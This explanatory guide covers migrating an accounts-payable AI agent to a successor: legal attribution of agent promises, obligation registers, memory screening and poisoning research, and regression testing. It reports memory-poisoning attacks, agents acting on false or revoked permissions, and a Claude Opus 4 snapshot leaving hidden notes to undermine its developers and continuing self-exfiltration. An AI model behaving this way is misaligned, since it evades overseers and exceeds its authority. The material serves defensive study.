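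A Chinese court reached a different result. An AI app invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised the user ¥100,000 if the answer was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the user sued the developer for nearly ¥10,000 and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in January 2026 that an AI system can't act as its provider's agent and that the app's promise didn't express the provider's intent, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. The app was a general assistant that nobody had asked to make commitments, whereas the company chose its accounts-payable agent to correspond with suppliers about money. Even so, a company with suppliers in several countries can't assume that one rule covers them all.

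### The UNCITRAL model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it provides clear default rules. It covers the formation, performance, modification and termination of contracts, so it could apply to an email in which an agent agrees to new payment terms.

Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on a procedure, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide separates attribution from liability, so other law decides what that person owes.

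Article 8, which countries can leave out, lets a company disown some actions. The other party can't rely on an action that the company couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If the accounts-payable agent promised €62,000 for an invoice of €6,200, the supplier should recognise a mistake. A promise to pay ten days after the invoice date would look like an ordinary business decision, so the company would probably have to honour it. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good. Article 8 would be little help to such a dealer if the price looked reasonable to the customer.

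These rules treat an automated system as a tool without legal personality. The company therefore owes the 37 obligations before the handover and still owes them afterwards, and only the work of fulfilling them moves to the successor. This changes if another company takes over the accounts department. In most legal systems, a debtor can't pass a debt to someone else and walk away without the creditor's consent, so the original company remains responsible unless the supplier agrees to release it. (Commitments that AI companies have made to their own models are a separate matter.)

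### Promises that no system recorded

Some promises won't appear in any search of the agent's records. A clerk may have told a supplier by telephone that the agent would sort out a problem by Friday. The agent may have paid one supplier a week early for a year, so that the supplier now plans its cash flow around early payment. The record of a session in which the agent made a promise may have been deleted on schedule.

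The company can look for outstanding obligations in two ways. It can have a model search the transcripts and sent emails for commitments, with a clerk checking each result, and it can ask staff and suppliers what they are waiting for. It can then use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many obligations are on neither, a method ecologists use to count animals. If the search finds 33 obligations, staff and suppliers report 20, and 16 are on both lists, the company knows of 33 + 20 − 16 = 37. The estimated total is 33 × 20 / 16, or about 41, so around four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two methods miss things independently, and both are likely to miss an obscure promise.

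The company also has to look for notices that the agent received. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot may receive a message that invokes a legal right and fail to send it to the right department. For example, a supplier might have told the agent that it has sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company. In many legal systems, a customer that ignores such a notice and pays the supplier may have to pay the finance company too. Fraudsters send similar messages, so somebody has to verify the notice before redirecting payments.

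If a supplier says the retired system made a promise but nobody can find a record of it, a clerk should ask the supplier for the email or screenshot and search the archive for it. The successor shouldn't decide whether to accept the claim, because it has no memory of the exchange and a supplier's confident account could easily persuade it.

### When the successor may renegotiate or refuse

The successor can do only what the company is entitled to do and has authorised it to do. By default, it should perform each obligation as it stands. It may ask a supplier for a later date if its standing rules allow that, but the original date holds until the supplier agrees in writing. The person who made an internal request can change or cancel it.

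A person must decide whether to refuse to carry out a promise the old agent made. Good reasons to refuse include that carrying it out would be illegal, that the company has already done so, or that the supplier must have known the promise was a mistake. The old agent's lack of authority is a weaker reason, because the supplier could not see a spending limit in the agent's prompt. Mondaq also notes that a customer may have a claim based on reliance even when the chatbot had no authority to change the terms. If a promise conflicts with a company rule, the successor should stop and report it early enough for someone to decide before the deadline.

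This review has to come before anyone freezes the list, because Deng and colleagues designed their method to preserve earlier commitments without reconsidering whether they were wise. The method would therefore carry out bad promises too.

### A register for the accounts-payable agent

The table shows six of the invented agent's 37 entries. A real register would name the accountable people and have a separate column for whether each entry is open, disputed or complete.

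| No. | What the company has to do | Beneficiary | Deadline | Evidence | Accountable person | What proves completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Send the receipt for invoice 4371, which is already paid | Supplier 58 | 22 January | Payment log; clerk's request in transcript 8790 | Accounts clerk | Delivery record from the mail server |
| 14 | Answer the supplier about invoice 4417 | Paper supplier | 30 January | Agent's email, transcript 8812 | Head of accounts payable | The reply, sent after a telephone check of the bank details |
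| 19 | Pay invoice 4433 after 10 days instead of 45 | Supplier 112 | 2 February | Agent's email, transcript 8866; no approval found | Head of accounts payable | Bank confirmation, or the supplier's written agreement to another date |
| 23 | Send a list of overdue invoices | Finance director | Last working day of each month | Scheduled task in the old harness | Senior clerk | The sent list, each month |
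| 28 | Check a notice that supplier 203 has sold its invoices, and redirect payment if it is genuine | Finance company | 10 February, before the next payment | Supplier's email, transcript 8835; not yet verified | Company lawyer | Note of the telephone check and the corrected payee record |
| 35 | Decide whether to pay a €150 late fee that the agent allegedly accepted | Supplier 77 | 5 February | Supplier's telephone call to a clerk; no record found | Head of accounts payable | Written decision sent to the supplier |

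Number 6 resembles the INV-42 case, and its entry includes the payment so that the successor doesn't repeat it. Number 19 needs a decision before the handover. The agent broke the company's terms, but the supplier had no obvious reason to doubt the offer, so paying early is probably cheaper than arguing. Number 23 has no end date. If the company shuts down the old harness without recreating the scheduled task, the lists will stop, and the finance director may not notice until the end of the month.

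The successor is never the accountable person. It can do the work and propose that an entry is complete, but software or a clerk closes the entry only after finding the evidence in the last column. Without that evidence, the entry stays open, even if the successor wrote in its transcript that it sent the email or made the payment.

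## Screening inherited memory for errors, attacks and hidden influence

The agent's 1,200 notes need checking, as its list of obligations did. A model's mistake usually ends with the conversation, but if the harness saves it as a note, it comes back in later sessions. The successor reads the note without knowing how it came about.

Suppose a clerk let the accounts-payable agent pay supplier 58 once without a purchase order during a computer failure, and the agent saved the note "Supplier 58 doesn't need purchase orders". The successor will probably treat the note as a company rule. It would do the same if the note had come from a fraudster's email, or if it had recorded a real rule that the company later withdrew.

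### Wrong and outdated notes

*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked errors deliberately inserted into the memory of an agent running a Qwen model. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control edit, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images supported the right answer. The model was also poor at finding the cause, and without feedback it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases.

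A note can also sound more certain than the remark it came from. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on ten tentative remarks that someone had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored all ten as plain facts, while a store that kept the original words did not. In another test, the person really had been promoted but then lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Using the stored facts, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These were small, constructed tests, and the last two figures come from only four sessions.

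Newer evidence doesn't reliably displace an old note. *STALE* (2026) examined a memory system called LightMem. When a new fact contradicted an old entry, the system's search found that entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed updating. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen models an outdated note alongside current evidence. The larger models resisted a plain note but did substantially worse when the note appeared newer than the evidence. A migration could create this problem by stamping every note with the transfer date, so the import should preserve the original dates.

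A successor might not check the source of an inherited note even when it can. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six inherited notes and let them check the sources of two before making a business decision. One note contained a prohibition that a later record had withdrawn. Six recent Claude and GPT models checked that note in only about a fifth of cases and obeyed the withdrawn prohibition in about three quarters of cases. When they checked it, they nearly always followed the newer record. Ten models from other developers showed the same weakness.

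Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note made no clear difference. Adding a one-sentence instruction to first check notes that limit one of the options raised the number of correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because in this test the outdated note limited exactly the option that the situation made tempting. The outdated note also only made the models too cautious, whereas an inherited note that allows something the company now forbids could do more harm.

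### Permissions that nobody gave

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies false permissions that arise without an attacker. One model read a simulated company history and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. Another model saw only this memory and had to carry out or refuse requests.

In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing system, which has no authority over permissions, still lists the caterer under lunches and refreshments. The model keeping the memory widens the permission to match that listing, and a second model places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

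The acting model carried out an average of 27.7% of forbidden requests when the memory-keeping model updated structured records after each batch of messages, and 0.8% when the memory-keeping model wrote the records from the full history all at once. Once a false permission was in memory, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues corrected the memory, the acting model did so in 1 of 390 trials.

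When a different acting model used the same memories, much as a successor would after a company's handover, the share of forbidden requests carried out changed by less than one percentage point. Both acting models had made no errors when given correct memories, so choosing a capable and obedient successor does not protect against a false permission in its notes.

Feeding the agent's own activity log back into the history also caused trouble. The memory-keeping models then created 171 permission records based only on the agent's entries, compared with 4 in a control. The accounts-payable agent could treat "paid supplier 58 without a purchase order" as permission to do it again.

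Marking an old permission as withdrawn may not stop a system from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some failed to record it, one recorded it but didn't show the mark to the application, and others returned the old policy despite the mark. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only under a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the withdrawn policy first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agent receives only the text of each policy, so it can't tell which one was withdrawn.

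### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory through material the agent handles in its normal work. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, which ran the same model. They checked whether the entry reached the memory store, then opened a new session to see whether it affected the agent's behaviour.

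| Agent | Harmful entry stored | Stored entries that affected a later session | Attempts that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% | About 43% |

Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the harness. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads stored memory only when the model searches for it. A successor whose harness puts all inherited notes in the prompt could therefore be affected by an old entry that its predecessor never looked up.

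*MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoned entries changed 55–67% of responses in ten undefended agents. The same agents completed 91–97% of tasks correctly without poisoned memory, so good results on ordinary tasks are weak evidence that a system can resist poisoning. Entries from another agent or a tool did more damage than entries from a user, and in a handover the whole store comes from another agent.

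Some published attack rates are higher, but they may overstate the danger in practice. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier study, which claimed over 95% success at inserting entries, mostly used idealised settings. Dash and colleagues also simplified some of their tests by supplying the harmful material as labelled text instead of having the agent retrieve it.

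Dash and colleagues then tried four filters designed to catch malicious instructions. The best caught 67.67% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of the harmful inputs with explicit signs of an attack but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information, and adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. Missing so many ordinary-looking inputs is a serious limitation for the accounts department, where the most damaging false entry may be a bank account number.

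### Messages left for a later instance

A predecessor could also try to influence its successor on purpose. The best-known report of such behaviour is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. *notes on claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes findings by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. When Apollo gave prompts that invited reasoning about sabotage to an early snapshot of the model, it sometimes left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. The passage reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) adds that these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice.

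In a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's servers if it believed it had already started one. Anthropic saw this as excessive deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model.

These findings come from one generation of models tested in artificial situations, and the hidden notes came from an unfinished version. They don't show how often a commercial agent would behave similarly, and the accounts-payable agent is far more likely to leave an honest mistake. Still, precautions take little effort. Having another model write the handover notes from the transcripts already helps, and anything the old agent addressed to its successor should go to a person rather than to the successor.

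Screening the text will miss influence that isn't in it, such as traits passed on through fine-tuning. The successor can also learn bad working habits from a perfectly accurate transcript.

### Provenance and labels

Staff already attach a source and an approver to each note the successor will act on. An item's provenance is the full record of who or what wrote it, when, and from which evidence. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) also gives each item a creation time that can't change, and separates sourced facts from the agent's own inferences. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, would add how long an item is valid, whether it conflicts with other items, and what it later influenced.

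The record has to affect what the successor can do. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) created 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one, the user stated the claim directly, so the agent was allowed to act on it. In the other, the claim came from a source that couldn't authorise the action, such as a tool or an outside document. The table shows averages for seven models that received a note of the claim.

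| What the model received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source mentioned in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, labelled by the least trusted source in its history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim, with a correct label for what it may authorise | 5.8% | 53.9% |
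| The correct label, and the source mentioned in the text | 2.7% | 53.9% |

General suspicion blocked useful and harmful actions alike, while correct labels blocked mostly harmful ones. Labels assigned by a model also worked in a test of the whole process, cutting forbidden actions from 59 out of 350 to 0 without reducing the number of permitted tasks completed. Zhan and colleagues chose the models for that test based on a small set of validation cases, so other combinations of models may do worse.

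A label must also stay attached when the content is rewritten. If the old agent summarises a stranger's email, the summary looks like the agent's own knowledge. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that any note derived from untrusted material should inherit its untrusted status. At the handover, the company should therefore look for each note's original source and not accept "written by the accounts-payable agent" as the source.

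Checking where a memory came from won't catch every error, even if the record of its origin is perfect. Shen and colleagues point out that a withdrawn policy passes this check because the organisation really did write it. Cerruti and colleagues tried keeping only permission records whose cited sources all had the authority to grant permission. This cut the share of forbidden requests carried out from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter discarded genuine permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority, and it kept some records that cited the right person but got the scope of the permission wrong.

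### Facts, instructions and permissions

The company is already putting its payment rules in the successor's standing rules, separate from the notes about suppliers. Only a named person should be able to add a rule, so that a sentence in an old email can't become one just by being repeated. But a model receives all its input as one stretch of text, so it may still obey an instruction it finds in the notes. Separating the rules from the notes also doesn't protect against false facts.

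Permissions need stricter treatment, because a permission can be genuine and still be out of date. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and confirmed on three systems that consent a user had given earlier could still take effect after the circumstances had changed. The successor should therefore inherit no permissions. The head of accounts payable goes through the old list, reissues the ones that still apply with a limit and an end date, and lets the rest lapse. (Passwords and access keys are a separate job, done when authority moves to the successor.)

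Permissions can also change after the handover, so the payment software should check the current list immediately before each payment. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose permission ended shortly before they acted. Without a final check, four of the five models made the forbidden change in all three attempts, and the benchmark's official scoring still gave them full marks. The check blocked every such change, but it works only if someone keeps the list up to date.

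### Quarantine

Some notes are neither clearly sound nor clearly wrong. *TRACE* (2026) describes a memory system that can accept a record, accept it with a qualification, quarantine it or reject it. Each quarantined record lists the evidence needed to decide whether to accept it, and the system reconsiders the record when that evidence arrives.

That design marks quarantined records but still lets the agent retrieve them. Kwon's results suggest this is risky. In his tests of access decisions, an "unverified" tag had no effect on two of five models. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped all the wrong approvals, but it also made all five models refuse to decide even when the memory was correct. The company should therefore keep quarantined notes where clerks can read them and the successor can't. Quarantined notes about people also need a deletion date.

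### Rebuilding from the original evidence

As with handover notes, working from the full record avoids errors that build up through repeated updates. In Cerruti and colleagues' tests, when models rebuilt the memory from the full history after every third batch of messages, the share of forbidden requests they carried out fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, with no loss of legitimate work on average. The models had to read up to three times as much text, though.

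The benefit of a rebuild can disappear quickly. In a small procurement test, the agent carried out 2.5% of forbidden requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The company should therefore do the final rebuild after the agent's last session, while it still has the transcripts.

Errors copied from a note or transcript can remain after the original is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* tests a design meant to limit this. It stores only past runs and their outcomes, writes new guidance for each task when needed, and then discards that guidance. The design did better than three other memory designs in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but mistakes can still return through the stored runs. When a clerk corrects a note, the old error should also be removed from any conversation the successor is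 still reading. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing the stored memory helped more than repairing the conversation alone, and that repairing both removed nearly all of the errors' effect.

A rebuild will also reproduce anything false in the evidence. If a fraudster's email is in the transcripts, a new note can repeat its claims, so clerks still have to confirm new bank details by telephone.

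### What a filter would do to the 1,200 notes

Suppose 12 of the agent's notes are corrupted and 1,188 are sound, and a filter catches 90% of corrupted notes but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average, it catches 10.8 corrupted notes, misses 1.2, and holds back about 59 sound ones. The table compares this invented filter with a stricter one and with the best one that Dash and colleagues tested, although they tested it on incoming text rather than stored notes.

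| Filter | Corrupted notes that pass | Sound notes held back |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.2 | 59 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 0.1 | 238 |
| Best tested filter, all attacks (67.67%, 1%) | 3.9 | 12 |
| Best tested filter, attacks that look like ordinary information (42.5%, 1%) | 6.9 | 12 |

If the hypothetical filter's errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one corrupted note passes. The stricter filter would catch nearly all the corrupted notes but hold back a fifth of the old agent's knowledge. The notes held back might include the warning that the paper supplier overcharges at the end of the quarter.

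The hypothetical filter flags roughly 70 notes, but only about 11 of them are corrupted. Deleting all 70 would discard more than five sound notes for each corrupted one. At five minutes per note, a clerk could check the flagged notes in about six hours, and checking the 1,130 notes that pass would take another 94 hours.

Whether a note is worth checking depends on how much damage it could do. Suppose a check takes five minutes of a clerk's time, costs €5 and always finds the fault. A note flagged by the filter has about a 15% chance of being corrupted, so it is worth checking if a false version could cost more than about €33. For a note that passed the filter, the chance is about 1 in 940, so the possible loss has to exceed about €4,700. It is therefore worth checking a note that could redirect a €6,200 payment even if it passed, but not a flagged note about how a supplier likes to be addressed.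 An attacker would also choose notes that move money, which makes those notes more likely to be corrupted and lowers the threshold for checking them.

### What a person should review

A person should therefore review every note that can authorise or redirect a payment, whatever the filter's result. Reviewing 200 such notes takes about 17 hours. The clerk needs an independent source to check memories against. When Kwon gave three models a false memory and a reliable staff directory to check it against, the models made every decision correctly.

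Having a second model review the memory is cheaper but seems unreliable. Cerruti and colleagues had models write eight versions of each memory and choose the best. At least one version was completely correct in 54.2% of cases, but the models chose a correct one in only about a quarter of cases. A separate reviewing model did only slightly better.

In *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), two human reviewers labelled 133 high-impact items, and most of their disagreements were over whether to reject a suspicious item or send it for further review. This matters little as long as both decisions keep the item away from the successor. The paper also warns against counting repetition as confirmation when the repeated records share an origin. For example, five notes about a new bank account that are all based on one email count as one piece of evidence.

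The company can give its clerks these rules:

| Kind of note | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or exception | "Supplier 58 doesn't need purchase orders" | Don't pass it on. The head of accounts payable issues a new rule or lets it lapse |
| Fact that can redirect or change a payment | A supplier's new account number | A clerk checks it against an independent source, even if the filter passed it |
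| Warning or observation | "Often overcharges at the end of the quarter" | Pass it on with its source. If flagged, quarantine it until a clerk has checked the transcripts |
| Minor preference | "Prefers invoice queries by email" | Pass it on unless flagged. If flagged, drop it |
| Message addressed to the successor, or a note with no traceable source | Advice from the old agent to its replacement | Keep it from the successor and send it to the security manager |

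## Testing the successor and switching authority to it

The successor now has its notes, a new search index and a register of open obligations, but nobody has shown that it can do the work. The company needs an acceptance test to decide whether the successor may pay suppliers, and it needs to write down the conditions for passing before the results come in. If the successor passes, the company then has to transfer the power to pay without leaving a time when both agents can pay the same invoice.

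### What twenty questions can show

A full test takes time, so Goyal and Ray also tried a short one. They used the score on 20 of the 160 questions about each history to predict the score on the other 140. Their predictions were off by an average of 9.5 percentage points for a new history, 10.0 for a new pair of models and 12.0 for a new memory format. For new formats, the predictions were also 3.1 points too high on average. They recommend the short test for ranking possible successors or stopping an obviously bad switch, and a full test before final approval. With an error of ten points, the short test can't reliably distinguish a successor that performs as well as its predecessor from one that performs a tenth worse.

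A perfect score doesn't settle the matter either. The 3/*n* rule used for the deletion pile gives only an approximate limit for so few cases. A successor that fails in a share *p* of all cases will pass 20 independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A successor that passes all 20 tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The accounts-payable agent produced 5,000 transcripts with payment decisions over 14 months, or about 360 a month. At that volume, a 14% failure rate would mean about 50 bad decisions a month.

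| Independent cases | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits hold only if the company draws the cases at random from the work the successor will do. Twenty questions about one supplier's contract provide little more evidence than a single question would.

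### Better models that fail old cases

A newer model can score higher overall and still fail at something the old one did well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as

NFR = Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some flips are due to chance. To separate these from real changes, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test, corrected for the number of items, ruled out chance. When they shuffled the model labels, the same procedure almost never found a change.

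| Upgrade | Kind of test | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
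| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes fail, so the shares should be lower for routine invoices. The drop in instruction following came almost entirely from formatting. When they used scoring that ignores small differences in layout, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.04 points below GPT-5.5. A clerk reading the answers might not notice such a change, but payment software that requires an exact format would reject those answers.

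Running each item once is an unreliable way to find declines. Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random and found 175 flips from right to wrong across all their comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Only 87 of these flips were on items that had reliably got worse. There were 202 such items, so the single runs missed 115 of them.

How often a new model fails where the old one succeeded depends on the prompt as well as the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the new model misjudged 4.8% of the cases the old one had judged correctly with one prompt, and 11.5% with another.

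For an agent that makes payments, the kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that every GPT-5.6 configuration tested scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5 configuration on 711 business workflows. In workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate record, or wrong values written to a system. The newer models had usually found the right information but then did more with it than the task required. Toloka sells evaluations and the workflows are private, so outsiders can't check the result. Even so, a test that checks only whether the correct payment was made would miss a duplicate payment.

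Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that identifies the cases most likely to go wrong, which would let a company test only those. They used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no signal worked everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while comparing how the two models rated the same answer helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Cases in which the old model had low confidence were more likely to flip in multiple-choice tests, but this pattern was weak for code, so a company can't limit its test to those cases.

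Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, because the old model made mistakes on some requests that the new one would have got right. This option isn't available after the old model is retired.

### Replaying cases the old agent handled correctly

Testers can compare a successor with the system it will replace, a baseline that the builders of an entirely new system don't have. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a software company, compared 11 possible replacements with Claude 3 Haiku as that model neared retirement. Claude 3 Haiku answered questions in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two of the candidates because they couldn't reliably produce the required format, three because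 they weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one because it was too slow. It counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, since a model that often says "I don't know" can have the same share of correct answers as one that often answers wrongly.

A model graded most of the answers, so Casey and colleagues first measured the grader against human judgments. On Verint's own questions, their best grader accepted 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If *c* is the true share of correct answers, then

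share accepted = 0.905 × *c* + 0.375 × (1 − *c*).

If this grader accepts 85% of the old model's answers and 75% of the new one's, solving for *c* gives accuracies of 90% and 71%. The models therefore differ by 19 points in accuracy, although their grades differ by only ten. The grader's error rates are also uncertain, because people had checked only 55 of these answers, and Casey and colleagues included that uncertainty in their comparison. For payments, the company can avoid the problem by having software compare the payee, amount and date with the correct ones.

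Casey and colleagues also found that rewriting the prompt for the new model, whether by hand or with automatic tools, brought no clear improvement. The invented company can start its tests with the old instructions and change them only where the successor fails.

The company could replay 300 closed cases that clerks have confirmed the old agent handled correctly, using a copy of the accounting system that can't send money. Each replay has to begin with the ledger and inbox as they were on the day the case arrived. The company also has to remove notes written after that date, because they may contain the outcome.

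Scoring should cover everything the successor does. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises checking the files, database records and outside services an agent touches as well as its final output. The copy also needs to keep any changes made during the test. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), simulated customer conversations quickly exposed failed tool calls, but the tools that change records returned invented replies, so lasting changes and side effects went untested. Using such tools, the company couldn't find out whether the successor would pay the same invoice twice.

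The old agent should also rerun the 300 cases before it is retired. The company chose them because the old agent got them right, but some of those successes will have been luck. If it succeeds 90% of the time on such cases, it will fail about 30 of the 300 when it runs them again. Without this rerun, the company would blame the successor for failures that have nothing to do with the change of model.

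Each agent should run each case at least five times. If the success rate on a case falls from 100% to 80%, one run has a 20% chance of revealing the drop, five have a 67% chance, and ten have an 89% chance. But repeats don't increase the number of independent cases, so the limit for 300 cases in the table above still applies. The clerks read only the cases in which the successor did worse.

### Shadow running

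Tests based on past cases can't cover new behavior by suppliers. In shadow running, the successor receives the same live inputs as the old agent, but the harness stops the successor from acting on the outside world. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends this stage for measuring how often real inputs differ from the test cases and for finding privacy leaks before they do harm.

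In the accounts department, the old agent keeps paying invoices while the successor reads each new one and logs the payment or email it would have sent. A clerk reviews the differences between the log and what the old agent did. The successor must see the ledger as it stood when the invoice arrived. Otherwise it may find the old agent's payment already there and correctly decide to do nothing, and the company won't learn what the successor would have done alone.

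Evidence that shadow running finds additional faults comes mainly from a simulation. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly upgraded the software skills of a simulated robot arm. Shadow running revealed 40% of the faults introduced by upgrades, and isolated tests had missed these. Replacing the skills without any checks gave a slightly higher task success rate than the full procedure (72.9% compared with 67.4%), but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe, while none were under the full procedure. The faults in this simulation may be quite different from those of an invoice agent.

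An uneventful shadow period is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's output for plausible-looking failures. Its first run on live data produced a false alarm that would have recurred daily, which the developers fixed before the official trial. The program then raised no alarms for 26 days. This shows that the false alarms had stopped, but not that the program would have caught a real failure. The company should therefore add a few invented problems to the successor's input, such as a duplicate invoice and an email with false bank details.

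Shadow running can't fully test how the successor handles a conversation, because if it would have asked a supplier a different question from the one actually sent, nobody learns what the supplier would have answered. The company can test this only by letting the successor send real emails, at first with a clerk's approval.

Large services often introduce a new version by giving it a small share of the traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting with 1–5%. For the accounts-payable agent, 5% would be 18 payment decisions a month, enough to reveal only gross faults. Two agents would also have the power to pay during that month. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests shadow running or human approval instead for agents that change records. The company should switch all the work at once and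 have a clerk approve every payment at first.

### What stays and what changes

A test decides whether the successor may take over. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, set out how to make the switch. They divide a working agent *A* into a part that persists and parts that an operator can replace:

*A* = *P* ▷ (*E*, *S*), with *P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*) and *E* = (*R*, *H*, *D*).

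The persistent part *P* consists of the agent's identity *I* (its name, relationships and values), its memory and unfinished work *M*, and its "body" *B* (its code, prompts, tools and policies). *E* contains the model *R*, the harness *H* and the host computer *D*. *S* is the channels people use to reach the agent, such as an email account. The symbol ▷ means that *P* runs on *E* and communicates through *S*.

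Under Zhao and Zhao's administrative definition, an agent that changes its model remains the same agent if *P* continues and someone has authorised the change. They do not claim that the agent will behave as before, and they note that an unauthorised copy might answer every question about its identity correctly.

Besides replacing the model, the fictional company has dropped some notes, rewritten others and moved its payment rules. The scheme allows such changes if the operator declares and authorises them separately, so the company needs a signed list of them. Without one, nobody could later tell whether a missing note was removed by a clerk or lost in the transfer.

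### The six phases and six invariants

| Phase | What it involves | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quiesce and fence | Stop taking new work, finish or cancel current work, and make systems reject the old agent | New invoices wait in a queue; the old agent completes the payment it has begun |
| 2. Checkpoint | Record the exact versions of identity, body, memory and pending work | IT saves the register, the notes and the position of the last email read |
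| 3. Validate | Check the saved files and what the new system can do before changing anything on it | Software compares file checksums, and IT confirms that the successor can open scanned invoices |
| 4. Bind | Connect the new model, accounts and credentials | The successor gets its own access to the ledger and email |
| 5. Rehydrate | Load the saved state and start new sessions | The successor loads the approved notes, without those in quarantine |
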